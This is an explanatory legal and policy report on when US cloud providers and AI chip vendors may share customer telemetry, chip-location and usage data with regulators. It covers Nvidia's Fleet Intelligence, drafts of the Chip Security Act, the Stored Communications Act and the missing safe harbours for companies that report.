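# Legal protection for cloud providers and chip vendors that share monitoring data with regulators, and its antitrust and privacy limits

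## What data do chip vendors and cloud providers hold, and why would a regulator want it?

Large AI models run on specialised processors in data centres, which relatively few companies design or rent out. These companies collect data on where the processors are, who uses them and how heavily, mostly for billing and maintenance. Governments now want some of this data too. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, wants to find chips that have reached countries their exporters had no licence to supply. Proposals for overseeing AI itself often depend on someone detecting when a customer trains a very large model.

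A company that shares such data with a regulator may face lawsuits or penalties for doing so. A safe harbour is a legal rule that shields the company from certain claims if it meets stated conditions, such as what data it shares, with which agency, and how. The rule does not require the company to share anything.

Chip vendors and cloud providers hold mostly telemetry, which is data that chips and data centres send about their own operation, such as location, utilisation, power draw and faults. Modern cars similarly send engine readings to their manufacturers. Compute is the processing power that developers use to train or run AI models. It can be measured in operations (single multiplications or additions) or in chip-hours (one chip in use for one hour). A chip vendor designs and sells AI processors, as Nvidia and AMD do. A cloud provider rents computing power to customers, which US rules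 call infrastructure as a service (IaaS).

### Four tiers of data

The data sorts into four tiers, which differ in who can see them and in how much they give away about a customer.

| Tier | Examples | Does the chip vendor see it? | Does the cloud provider see it? | Does confidential computing hide it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and billing records | Name, address, payment details, login addresses | For its own buyers, seldom for their tenants | Yes | No |
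| Usage totals | Chip-hours, power, network traffic | Only if the operator runs the vendor's monitoring software | Yes | Not the chip-hours or the power draw |
| Chip location | Data centre, country | At best an estimate, if the chip reports back | Yes, for its own chips | No |
| Contents | Models, training data, code | No | Stores them but does not normally look | Yes |

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) draws on cloud providers' privacy policies and interviews with six providers. It finds that providers already collect customers' names, payment details and IP addresses, and record what hardware each customer rents and how many hours it runs. A determined customer can fake much of the identity information, but the hardware and hours are harder to fake because the provider measures them itself for billing.

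A chip vendor holds less data than a cloud provider. It knows who bought its chips, though it often sells through resellers rather than directly to the final owner, and it ordinarily has no reason to know which tenants a cloud provider has put on them. After a chip ships, the vendor can't track it unless software on the machine reports back. A cloud provider knows where its own chips are because it runs them. The user's location is a separate fact that belongs with the identity records, because a chip in Virginia can serve someone logged in from almost anywhere.

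Customer content sits on the provider's machines, but Heim and colleagues report that providers do not open it without permission unless they must do so to keep the service running or the law compels them. This limit comes from policy and contract, so a court order can override it. Confidential computing, a hardware protection, keeps data encrypted from the cloud operator even while the chip processes it, so the operator has no readable content to hand over. The operator can still see the customer's name, the length of the rental and how much electricity the chips use.

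All this assumes that the provider and the customer are different companies. Some leading AI developers run their own data centres, where the company under scrutiny also holds the usage totals.

### What Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence reports

Nvidia has published an unusually full account of what a vendor can collect. Its Fleet Intelligence service monitors data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI work). Nvidia announced the service in December 2025 as opt-in, and said that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. It made the service generally available in May 2026, free to GPU owners, operators and cloud tenants. The customer installs a small program on each machine, which can read the machine's state but cannot change any settings. The program streams its readings to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, where the customer views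 them on a dashboard. Nvidia therefore receives the data routinely, but a regulator receives it only if Nvidia or the customer passes it on.

According to Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale*, the program records each GPU's serial number, the machine's software versions, and its private and public IP addresses. It then keeps reporting power draw, temperature, memory use, faults, traffic between chips, and the share of time that the tensor cores (the circuits that do AI's matrix arithmetic) are busy. The document's list includes no customer code, data or models. The service keeps the data it collects for 365 days by default, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*.

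The list has no field for location either. Customers can sort their machines into location groups, but they assign the labels themselves, so the labels are weak evidence of where a machine is. The public IP address is a better clue. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, citing a Reuters report, describes another method, in which the service estimates a chip's location from the time a signal takes to travel between the chip and Nvidia's servers, about as accurately as IP geolocation. That may be enough to tell Malaysia from Germany, but it is much less useful for telling Singapore from the Malaysian city across the strait.

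A chip's identity is easier to verify on newer hardware. Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs can sign a record of their configuration with a certificate held on the chip, and Nvidia checks the signature. Fleet Intelligence does not offer this check for the older Hopper generation, which includes the widely used H100, so an H100's serial number is only as trustworthy as the machine that sent it.

Monitoring is no longer opt-in for every customer. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said that it would require Fleet Intelligence for neocloud providers (newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. It said this would let them verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. The tool then covered over 100,000 GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cites a report that cloud providers in the region must join a monitoring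 programme to qualify as official partners. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, quotes an executive at a reseller with customers in Malaysia, who would gladly promise to install the tool if that helped to win approval for the chips. Customers in that position consent under some pressure, which may weaken a company's legal defence if it later relies on their consent.

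### Telling training from other work without reading it

Training means repeatedly adjusting a model's internal numbers using a large body of data. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. Both use the same chips, but a large training run repeats one cycle for weeks across thousands of synchronized chips, while inference rises and falls with user demand.

A cloud provider's billing records show which customers have rented hardware that could train a frontier model, which in 2024 meant tens of thousands of chips joined by a very fast network. Heim and colleagues suggest checking this first, which rules out nearly all customers. For the rest, the provider checks whether the chips run at a fairly constant load, whether traffic among them follows the regular patterns of a training job spread over many machines, and whether little data passes to or from the internet. It can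 also ask the customer what the job is and follow up if the answer doesn't match the readings. Many of these readings are also on Nvidia's maintenance list, so data that a vendor gathers to catch failing parts could also help detect training.

A chip's electric current is a strong signal of the kind of work it is doing, at least in the laboratory. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes an experiment in which a probe measured the current feeding a single Nvidia H200, a chip similar to the H100. Using five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs, the researchers' classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. The researchers also tried to disguise training as inference in four ways, and a hardened detector caught three of them at least 99% of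 the time.

Conditions in a data centre are less controlled than in a test of a single chip, and finer measurement can greatly slow the workload. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) cites an earlier method that recognises inference with 87–93% accuracy but adds 1,200–5,300% to the running time. No customer would accept that delay, which is why there is interest in readings that don't slow the workload. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also warns that developers now put more computing into inference and into adapting finished models, and that the readings may no longer separate training from inference as the two come to resemble each other.

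Even a good classifier makes mistakes, and here a mistake can mean reporting an innocent customer to the government. Heim and colleagues thought that even a 5% error rate might be too high. Suppose a provider checks 1,000 large jobs, of which 10 are training runs that a regulator would want to know about, and its classifier is wrong 3% of the time in either direction. It will flag nearly all of the 10 and about 30 of the others, so about three-quarters of the reports would concern customers who had done nothing reportable. Asking customers about flagged jobs first would prevent some of these false reports, but it would also warn customers with something to hide.

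### Smuggled chips and very large training runs

An export licence covers a specific buyer and destination, but chips are small and easy to resell. Inspectors could use location verification, a check that a chip is in or near the country where it should be, to decide which warehouses to visit. The Chip Security Act centres on this check. A chip licensed for Malaysia that responds from another country is a clear lead, while one that stops responding is a weaker lead because it may have broken down. Smugglers are unlikely to install monitoring software voluntarily, so the method works best on chips whose first owner enrolled them, which is presumably why Nvidia required enrolment for a whole class of buyers.

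A company barred by export controls from buying chips may be able to rent them in a third country instead of smuggling them. Martin reports that BIS issued rules in November 2026 meant to prevent this. Cloud providers' identity records are therefore relevant to export control too.

The case for monitoring large training runs is that new capabilities, and the risks that come with them, have tended to appear first in the models trained with the most compute. Developers largely report on themselves, and Heim and colleagues argue that cloud providers' records would let the government check those reports independently, much as it uses banks' records to check for money laundering. In 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would require cloud providers to report large training runs by foreign customers.

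To find a diverted chip, a regulator needs the chip's location and its owner's identity. To spot a large training run, it needs the customer's identity and usage totals. It doesn't need the contents of customers' workloads for either purpose, and those are what customers guard most closely and the law tends to protect most strongly. It would need them only for more detailed questions, such as which data went into a model.

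### A running example

Suppose a US cloud provider rents 20,000 H100-class chips to a customer based abroad, which runs them continuously. The customer also owns other chips, which it has enrolled in the chip vendor's monitoring service. The vendor notices that some of these have started sending responses from a country for which nobody holds an export licence.

The provider can work out roughly how much compute the customer has used. Take the peak speed of each chip as 10¹⁵ operations per second, a round figure, and assume 40% utilisation, meaning that the chips achieve 40% of that peak on average. Together they perform

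20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 8 × 10¹⁸ operations per second.

A useful benchmark is 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in a 2023 US executive order on AI that President Trump has since revoked. At 8 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, reaching it would take 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 145 days, and the invoice would list about 69 million chip-hours.

The answer depends heavily on utilisation, which is not on the invoice. The customer would need 193 days at 30% utilisation and 58 days at the theoretical maximum of 100%. Before day 58, the provider can rule out a run of that size on these chips. After that, it has to measure utilisation or guess it. Even a correct total is only an upper limit on the compute used to train any single model, since the customer may have trained several smaller models or served a finished one to its users the whole time.

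The vendor has a location estimate that a rerouted network connection might explain, and the provider has a large, steady customer of the kind it would normally welcome. Neither fact proves wrongdoing, but together they are much more suspicious, and no one can combine them unless at least one of the companies shares its information.

Volunteering this information to a regulator carries risks. The customer's contract probably promises confidentiality, and the Stored Communications Act limits what communications and cloud providers may disclose about their customers. If the customer has staff in Europe, their names and login addresses are personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law. If the customer had split its work evenly between two cloud providers, each would have seen only 10,000 chips and half the total. They could have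 discovered the whole only by comparing records with a competitor, which raises questions under competition law. And if the suspicion turns out to be wrong, the company has reported a good customer to the government. A lawyer at either firm would therefore have reason to advise waiting for a subpoena, and a safe harbour would be meant to change that advice.

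## Which laws require vendors to report, and which are proposed?

A company that hands over data because the law compels it is much safer legally than one that volunteers it. Cloud contracts usually let the provider disclose what the law requires, and US courts generally excuse a company from a promise that a valid government order prevents it from keeping. A reporting mandate therefore gives a company some of the protection of a safe harbour, but only for the data it requires. If a company must report a chip's location and also reports the customer's usage totals, the mandate doesn't cover the totals.

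US export law has long relied mostly on requests for records. Exporters must keep records of their transactions for five years, and BIS can ask to see them or issue a subpoena. The export rules also forbid anyone to service a controlled item they know was exported illegally. In the running example, a vendor that concludes the customer's chips have reached an unlicensed country must stop supporting them, but that rule doesn't require it to tell BIS why.

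### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would come closest to creating a standing duty to report. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) that May, and Representative Bill Huizenga sponsored the House version. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten text 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. In June, Huizenga rewrote it again and offered it as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives published that text as *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

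The defence bill matters because Congress passes one nearly every year. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated version for fiscal 2027 on 8 December. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that this version includes the Chip Security Act and that Congress was on track to pass the defence bill within days. Five days earlier, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, where Cotton's bill had been pending since its introduction, had backed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The defence bill was not yet law on 9 December. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that it was due before the House Rules Committee that day and would then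 go to final votes in both chambers.

The terms had changed considerably by June, and the negotiators may have changed them again afterward. A company should check every point below against the enacted section before relying on it.

| | May 2025 Senate bill | March 2026 House committee text | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for requiring security mechanisms on exported chips | 180 days after enactment | One year | One year |
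| Duty to report to BIS | Yes | Yes, the final rule must include one | Commerce may include one |
| What triggers a report | Credible information that a chip is in the wrong place, has gone to the wrong user or has suffered tampering | A check fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern | The same as in March |
| Who must supply data for Commerce's record of chips | Licence holders | Licence holders and others in the supply chain | Anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding, overseeing or exporting the chip |

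### When a check fails

The June amendment gives Commerce several ways to verify where chips are. Inspectors can visit the data centre, a reliable company can attest that it still has all its chips, or a chip can respond to a signal from a "landmark" server at a known location. Commerce may accept other methods and may set different requirements for different regions and companies.

The signal method uses the speed of light in optical fibre, about 200 kilometres per millisecond, to limit how far away a chip can be. Because the signal has to travel both ways, a chip that responds within 10 milliseconds can be no more than about 1,000 kilometres from the landmark. If the landmark is in Singapore, a response that fast rules out China. But congestion and detours also delay signals, so the check may fail to confirm the location of a chip that is where it should be. A response that takes 40 milliseconds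 shows only that the chip is within about 4,000 kilometres of Singapore, which includes southern China.

Under the May 2025 version of the Chip Security Act, a licence holder would have to report once it had credible information that something was wrong. The March text, quoted at length in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would instead require a report whenever the check fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, after a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism. Evidence of tampering would also require a report. The newer trigger would produce more reports about innocent customers, but the accusation in each would be less serious. A vendor can more easily defend a factual statement about its own system, such as "this chip has not responded for three weeks", than a claim that a customer smuggled something.

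In another respect the newer trigger is narrower, because it covers only diversion to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or another that Commerce names. In the running example, the May 2025 bill would cover chips that turned up anywhere other than the place named in the licence. The later texts would cover them only if the check could not rule out a destination of concern.

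BIS is a small agency and could receive a large number of reports. If 1% of the roughly 100,000 GPUs in Nvidia's monitoring service failed a monthly check for harmless reasons, BIS would receive about 1,000 reports a month from that service alone. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the March text would add work equal to that of 10 full-time employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. Those employees would also write the regulations and process licences.

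### "Includes" and "may include"

The most important change for liability is that the June amendment lets Commerce choose whether to require reporting. The March text required Commerce to issue a final rule that "includes a reporting requirement", but under the amendment the final rule "may include" one. If Commerce leaves it out, a vendor that reports a silent chip is making a voluntary disclosure and can't argue in its defence that the law compelled the report.

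The amendment also doesn't specify which companies would have to report. It directs Commerce to consult the public on that question, on how the companies should share information securely with one another, and on how they should submit their notifications. Sharing information is a delicate matter for competitors, and the amendment doesn't specify how they should do it.

Commerce could fill some of the gap with a separate power. It may keep a record of the location and current end user of each covered chip abroad, and may require companies to supply the information. The 2025 bill applied this requirement only to licence holders. The June list is much longer and would include a chip designer that sold through a reseller and never held a licence. The Congressional Budget Office treated the equivalent part of the March text as a new mandate on private companies. It expected companies to have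 the information readily available and put the cost below $214 million a year, the threshold for an expensive private-sector mandate under federal budget law.

A vendor worried about liability might therefore prefer Commerce to demand the data, because the disclosure would then be compelled. But Commerce doesn't have to create the record, and Rehman criticises the March text for leaving this optional.

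The record may also contain less about cloud customers than its description suggests. The amendment does not define "end user". Existing export regulations use the term for the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses the item, which fits the company running a data centre better than a tenant who rents its chips for a month. More importantly, the section would not apply to chips inside the United States. If the 20,000 rented chips in the running example are in Virginia, the section would not require the cloud provider to report the customer's training run, even though the customer is abroad.

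### What protection the reporter gets

The June amendment gives companies that report neither immunity from lawsuits nor an antitrust exemption. It does apply the export-control statute's confidentiality provision, which restricts what the government may do with the information. That helps customers and may make companies more willing to report, but it gives them no defense if a customer sues them for handing over the information.

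The penalties, however, are clear. A breach of the section would count as a breach of the Export Control Reform Act, the main US export-control statute, under which civil fines can reach twice the value of the transaction. Companies would probably report too much, because they would rather annoy a customer than risk such a fine. The rule would not protect any report that went beyond it.

FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that BIS cannot keep up with smuggling without technology that would "require and enable companies to report potential diversion". The drafts require a fair amount of reporting but do less to enable it, at least for companies whose main obstacle is legal risk.

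Foreign law is one such obstacle. The June text directs Commerce to clarify how its rules would apply in countries with data-privacy or data-localisation laws (which require certain data to stay in the country), and to be flexible where those laws call for it. Commerce could therefore accept an inspection in one country and a signal check in another. But Commerce cannot excuse a company in a European or Chinese court, where a US statute is not automatically a defence.

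Under one clause of the bill, nothing in the section directs Commerce to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's functioning, such as a kill switch (which would let someone disable the chip remotely) or geofencing (software that stops a chip from working outside a permitted area). Supporters and critics often describe the bill as barring kill switches, but the clause is weaker than a ban, and another clause preserves whatever other enforcement powers Commerce has. The section also does not direct Commerce to impose location checks that need physical changes to hardware, so older chips could qualify through software.

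Some lawmakers seem to have noticed the antitrust gap. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks proposed an amendment to the Senate's defence bill on collaboration over "adversarial threats and AI security risks", according to the Congressional Record. Its definitions appear to begin with the antitrust laws, which the drafters would have little reason to define unless they expected rivals to share information. The amendment was separate from the Chip Security Act, and the Senate set it aside for possible later action.

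### Can the vendors do it?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that "of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review interview. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

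A sponsor's memory of a private conversation is weak evidence. Nvidia provided better evidence less than three weeks after the interview, when it decided to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for many foreign cloud providers. That decision makes it hard to argue that monitoring is infeasible for new chips with cooperative owners. It is much weaker evidence about chips already in a smuggler's hands, or about whether an estimate good enough for a dashboard is good enough for a legal duty backed by fines.

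The June amendment softens the mandate in response to the industry's doubts. Commerce would first have to study the options and report to Congress within 210 days, and could require only techniques that were feasible when the law took effect. It could also waive the requirements if they put US companies at an undue disadvantage, after giving Congress 30 days' notice. However, a company would have no compulsion defence for sharing data once Commerce had waived the requirement to share it.

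### Cloud customers and large training runs

A rule that the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 would have required US cloud providers to verify the identity of every foreign customer. Providers would also have had to report, generally within 15 days, when they knew of a transaction with a foreign person that could result in the training of a large AI model capable of assisting malicious cyber activity. The report would have included the customer's name, address, payment details, IP addresses and security practices. It would also have given the training run's estimated number of operations, expected start and end dates, and type of chip.

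A provider could fill in much of this from its billing records, but it could not easily judge what the finished model would be able to do, which was one reason the industry objected. Objectors included the software trade group BSA and the technology think tank ITIF. Cloud companies and their allies worried that providers would have to investigate workloads they had promised not to look at, and that foreign customers would move to non-US providers. The second worry is hard to dismiss because a customer that wants to avoid a report can rent elsewhere, though in 2024 few foreign providers could offer tens of thousands of connected top-end chips.

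The proposal based its identity checks on an executive order that President Trump signed in January 2021, and its training reports on President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. Commerce had not issued a final rule by then, so cloud providers were never required to comply.

Both orders used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute behind most US sanctions. Under its safe harbour, nobody is liable in any court for something done in good faith under the statute or its regulations. If the 2024 rule had taken effect, a provider that reported a foreign customer in good faith would have had a strong defence to a US lawsuit. The Chip Security Act builds on the Export Control Reform Act instead, and the June text includes no comparable protection.

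### Reporting as the price of a licence

BIS can also get information by attaching conditions to exports. In January 2026, it began reviewing applications to sell H200-class chips to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. Among other conditions, an applicant must have an independent laboratory in the United States test the chips and show that the buyer screens its own customers and prevents unauthorised remote use. These are know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which exporters and buyers accept to complete a sale.

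The Congressional Budget Office does not count licence conditions as mandates, because nobody is entitled to an export licence. This is a budget accounting rule, but a customer's lawyer could similarly argue that the vendor's disclosure was voluntary because the vendor chose to apply for the licence. The vendor can answer that the condition bound it once it had the licence. It would do better to avoid the dispute by telling customers about the condition in the sales contract.

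Chip rentals are harder to regulate this way because BIS has traditionally not treated remote use of a chip as an export. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, would extend export controls to foreign persons who use controlled chips over a network. The bill contains no general duty to report customers, but it would affect cloud providers indirectly. If a rental required a licence, BIS could attach conditions to that licence, and the provider would have to know who the customer is to tell whether one is required. The BIS rules of November 2026 on rented chips have a similar aim.

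### The Defense Production Act

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President require companies to provide information needed to carry out the Act. The Biden administration used it to question AI developers. In September 2024, BIS proposed requiring quarterly reports from anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and from owners of very large computing clusters. The rule would have covered clusters that could theoretically perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second and had a fast enough internal network. The 20,000 chips in the running example reach 2 × 10¹⁹, a fifth of that threshold, so the provider would not have had to report them as a separate cluster. This proposal had also not been finalized when Trump revoked the order behind it.

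Section 705 is nonetheless attractive to companies because of section 707, under which nobody is liable for damages or penalties for an act that results from complying with a rule or order under the Act, even if a court later finds the rule invalid. The Supreme Court held in *Hercules v. United States* (1996) that this gives a company immunity but does not require the government to cover its losses. A cloud provider that answered a section 705 survey could therefore use section 707 as a defence against a customer's claim for breach of confidence, but only for data that the survey requested.

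Congress made section 707 permanent, but it must periodically renew section 705. The 2018 renewal ran until 30 September 2025, so a new survey would need a later extension. An agency would also have to show that the information served the Act's purpose of maintaining the industries that national defence depends on. That is easier to argue for a survey of national AI computing capacity than for a tip about one customer.

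### The European Union and the US states

The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks if its general-purpose model passes 10²⁵ training operations. The customer in the running example could pass that threshold in about 15 days, and would have to notify the Commission if it meant to offer the model in the EU. The Act does not require the cloud provider or the chip vendor to report the customer's training run.

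California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose duties on the developers of the largest models but not on the companies that supply their chips. A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer who rented enough computing power to train a covered model, ask whether the customer intended to train one, and keep the records for seven years in case the state's attorney general requested them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, and SB 53, which became law the following year, does not include these requirements.

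## What liability does a US company risk if it shares customer data voluntarily?

A company that gives a customer's data to BIS when no law requires it may be liable for doing so. For a cloud provider, most of the risk comes from the Stored Communications Act, which limits what providers may volunteer to the government and what the government may demand from them. Congress passed the Act in 1986 because businesses had begun to keep data on other companies' computers, and it was doubtful that the Constitution protected records kept there. A customer could also sue for breach of contract, misuse of its trade secrets or, if the company's report was wrong, defamation.

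### Does the Act cover cloud providers and chip vendors?

The Act applies to two kinds of service. An electronic communication service lets people send and receive messages. The U.S. Code's *Definitions for chapter* defines a remote computing service as "the provision to the public of computer storage ..." over an electronic communications system. Renting out AI chips over a network fits that definition well. In *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem*, Salgado and Litt (2024) found that it very closely matches the definition of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) in the customer-reporting rule that Commerce proposed that year. Salgado was Google's director of law enforcement and information security for 13 years, and Litt was the top lawyer at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a privacy advocacy group, reached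 the same conclusion in its *Comments on Commerce Dept. KYC NPRM* (2024).

A cloud provider should therefore assume that the Act covers it, although the Act never defines "processing services". *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* (Pell and Salgado, 2026) proposes that Congress add a definition.

The words "to the public" matter too, because an AI developer that runs its own data centre for its own staff does not serve the public. The Department of Justice's *Quick Reference Guide* lists non-public providers as free to volunteer customer records to the government. It is less clear whether a company serves the public if it leases a whole data centre to one AI developer under a negotiated contract. In *Andersen Consulting v. UOP* (1998), a federal court in Illinois held that a company that let a contractor use its internal email system was not serving the public. The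 data centre company could cite that decision, but it would have trouble if its website offered chips to anyone who could pay.

In *Snap v. Superior Court* (2024), the California Court of Appeal read the Act more narrowly, holding that it does not restrict companies such as Snap and Meta, because they access customers' data for their own business purposes. The California Supreme Court took up the case (Electronic Frontier Foundation, 2025). The Court of Appeal's reasoning applies less well to cloud providers, which do not normally look at what customers store, as Heim and colleagues found. Cloud providers do use customers' usage records for billing and planning, but if that took a company outside the Act, the Act would protect almost nobody's records.

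Selling chips is neither kind of service. If a chip only reports its location to the vendor, the vendor is the recipient of a message and is not storing or processing anything for the public. But the Act applies separately to each service a company runs, according to Mondaq's *Stored Communications Act Practical Considerations*. A vendor that also rents out computing power is a covered provider for that part of its business.

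Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence falls somewhere in between. Nvidia stores and analyses customers' readings and shows them on a dashboard, which a customer could describe as storage and processing for the public. In 2018, a federal court found that the Act covered even Royal Caribbean, a cruise line, as Perkins Coie's *Offer Wi-Fi or Internet Service to Customers* reports. Nvidia could answer that it receives the readings for its own use, but that is less convincing because the service exists largely to show customers the state of their own machines.

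### What counts as a customer record

Section 2702(a)(3) bars a covered provider from knowingly giving a governmental entity any record "pertaining to a subscriber to or customer of such service". A governmental entity is a US federal, state or local agency, so BIS is one. The Act is stricter about the contents of customers' communications, which a provider may not disclose to anyone unless an exception applies.

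Names and payment details are clearly customer records. Whether usage totals are is less clear, because the Act doesn't define "pertaining to". The Department of Justice's *Sharing Cyberthreat Information Under 18 USC § 2702(a)(3)* (2014) concludes that a provider may share aggregate figures as long as they reveal nothing about a particular customer. A provider could report a surge in traffic across its whole network, but not the total traffic at an internet address assigned to one customer. By the same reasoning, the provider in the running example could tell BIS how many chip-hours its customers used in total last month, but not that this customer has used 69 million.

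Leaving out the customer's name might not help, because the figure would still describe one customer and few companies rent 20,000 chips at once. Even a total across all customers may be unsafe to share if a neocloud has only two or three tenants.

The paper is the department's opinion, and courts need not follow it. The department also acknowledges the counterargument that Congress wrote explicit exceptions for aggregate data into the privacy laws for telephone and cable companies but not into this one.

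Whether a report of chip location discloses a customer record depends on what else the report includes. If the provider says that it runs 20,000 H100s in Virginia, it is describing its own property, but adding that this customer rents them discloses a customer record. The chips that the vendor located abroad belong to the customer, so a report about them pertains to a customer. The vendor would have to argue that the Act does not cover its monitoring service.

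### When a provider may volunteer records

The most useful of the exceptions in Section 2702(c) is customer consent. If a provider's contract says it will report specified data to BIS in specified circumstances, a customer who signs it has a weak basis for complaint. A vague clause about sharing information with authorities would be much more open to dispute. Consent under the Act doesn't settle whether the customer has also waived its Fourth Amendment rights.

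A provider may also disclose records when doing so is "necessarily incident" to running the service or protecting its own rights or property. This exception applies when a customer is stealing computing time or attacking the provider's network. A large training run by a paying customer does not threaten the provider's property. The provider might argue that it disclosed the records to protect itself from an export-control fine, but a court could easily decline to read the exception that broadly.

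The emergency exception applies if the provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. Before Congress relaxed the exception in 2006, the provider needed a reasonable belief that the danger was immediate, according to the amendment history in Counsel Stack's *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records*. The Center for Democracy & Technology still describes the test as imminent danger, which is stricter than the current wording. Even the relaxed test hardly fits a 145-day training run, though it might cover a customer whom the provider catches planning a physical attack.

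Outside the Act, the cyber-threat sharing law CISA 2015 separately authorises companies to share some security data.

### The same records can go to almost anyone else

The Act bans providers from sharing records only with governmental entities, and section 2702(c)(6) lets them give the same records to anyone else. Under this Act, the cloud provider could tell the chip vendor, a competitor or a newspaper about the customer's 69 million chip-hours, but it could not tell BIS. It could apparently tell the Malaysian government too, because the Act's definition of a governmental entity covers only US bodies. A customer could object that, on this reading, Congress would have had no reason to add a separate exception in 2018 for certain orders from foreign governments.

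The Act's origins help explain the difference. According to the Department of Justice paper, Congress passed it in 1986 in response to Supreme Court rulings that people may lose constitutional protection for records they entrust to a business. Congress mainly wanted to fill that gap in the limits on government, and it left most private sharing of records to contracts and other laws.

The provider might therefore be able to tell the vendor what it knows, and if the Act does not cover the vendor, the vendor could pass everything to BIS. But if the provider expected that to happen, the customer could argue that the provider had knowingly given the records to the government through the vendor. A standing arrangement to forward records would be especially hard to defend.

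### What a customer could recover

Customers can sue under section 2707 (Justia, *Civil action*, 2019). A customer who wins recovers their actual losses plus any profit the provider made from the violation, with a minimum of $1,000. The court may add legal costs and, if the violation was wilful or intentional, punitive damages. Customers have two years to sue after they discover the disclosure or reasonably could have discovered it. A provider that voluntarily shares customer records does not commit a crime under the Act.

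The $1,000 minimum is irrelevant for a single large customer but matters more if a provider hands over records in bulk, because 50,000 affected customers could claim at least $50 million in total. Courts disagree about whether a customer with no actual losses can claim the minimum. The federal appeals court in *Van Alstyne v. Electronic Scriptorium* (2009) held that such a customer cannot.

The customer in the running example is foreign, but that probably gives the provider no defence. In *Suzlon Energy v. Microsoft* (2011), another federal appeals court held that the law protects foreign citizens whose emails are stored in the United States.

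Good intentions do not protect a provider from liability either. The customer must show that the provider acted knowingly or intentionally, but according to vLex's *Civil Violations (Section 2707)*, courts have held that this does not require bad faith. A provider that deliberately emails a customer's records to BIS has acted knowingly, even if it sincerely believed the law allowed it.

The Act has a good-faith defence, but it covers only reliance on specific things, chiefly a court order, a warrant, a grand jury subpoena or a statutory authorisation. A provider's honest suspicion of smuggling does not qualify, and neither does an informal phone call from a BIS agent. Where the defence applies, it is unusually strong, because it defeats claims under "this chapter or any other law". A provider that relied in good faith on a court order could therefore also use the defence against a contract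 or trade-secret claim.

### How the government can compel disclosure

Once BIS suspects a customer, it can lawfully get many of the same records. The U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* (section 2703) sets out the ways to do this. With a subpoena authorised by statute, an agency can obtain a customer's name, address, payment details and network address, the length and type of service, and the times and durations of its sessions. The agency doesn't have to notify the customer.

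That list was written for telephone and internet accounts, but it could reveal a good deal about an AI customer. If the type of service is "20,000 H100s" and the records show when the customer started and stopped using them, BIS can calculate the chip-hours. The government would still need a court order or a warrant to get power draw and utilisation, which fall under other records. Detailed logs of the addresses from which a customer connected may also need a court order, according to the Center for Democracy & Technology.

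To get the court order, the government must offer specific facts showing reasonable grounds to believe that the records are relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation. BIS and prosecutors could meet that test in a smuggling case, because wilful export violations are crimes. A regulator that only wanted to know about large training runs could not meet it, because training a large model is not a crime. The regulator would need the customer's consent or a new statute.

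A reporting rule is not one of the routes in section 2703 either, which was Salgado and Litt's main objection to Commerce's 2024 proposal. An agency can't override a statute by regulation, and they argued that the general emergency-powers law behind the proposal didn't override the later and more specific Stored Communications Act. A provider that complied could still have claimed good-faith immunity under the emergency-powers law, but a court might have struck down the rule it relied on. The Center for Democracy & Technology suggested that Commerce drop the reports or limit them to companies outside the Act. It objected to the record-keeping duties on privacy grounds but thought the Act allowed them, so a regulator could require providers to keep good records and then subpoena those it needed.

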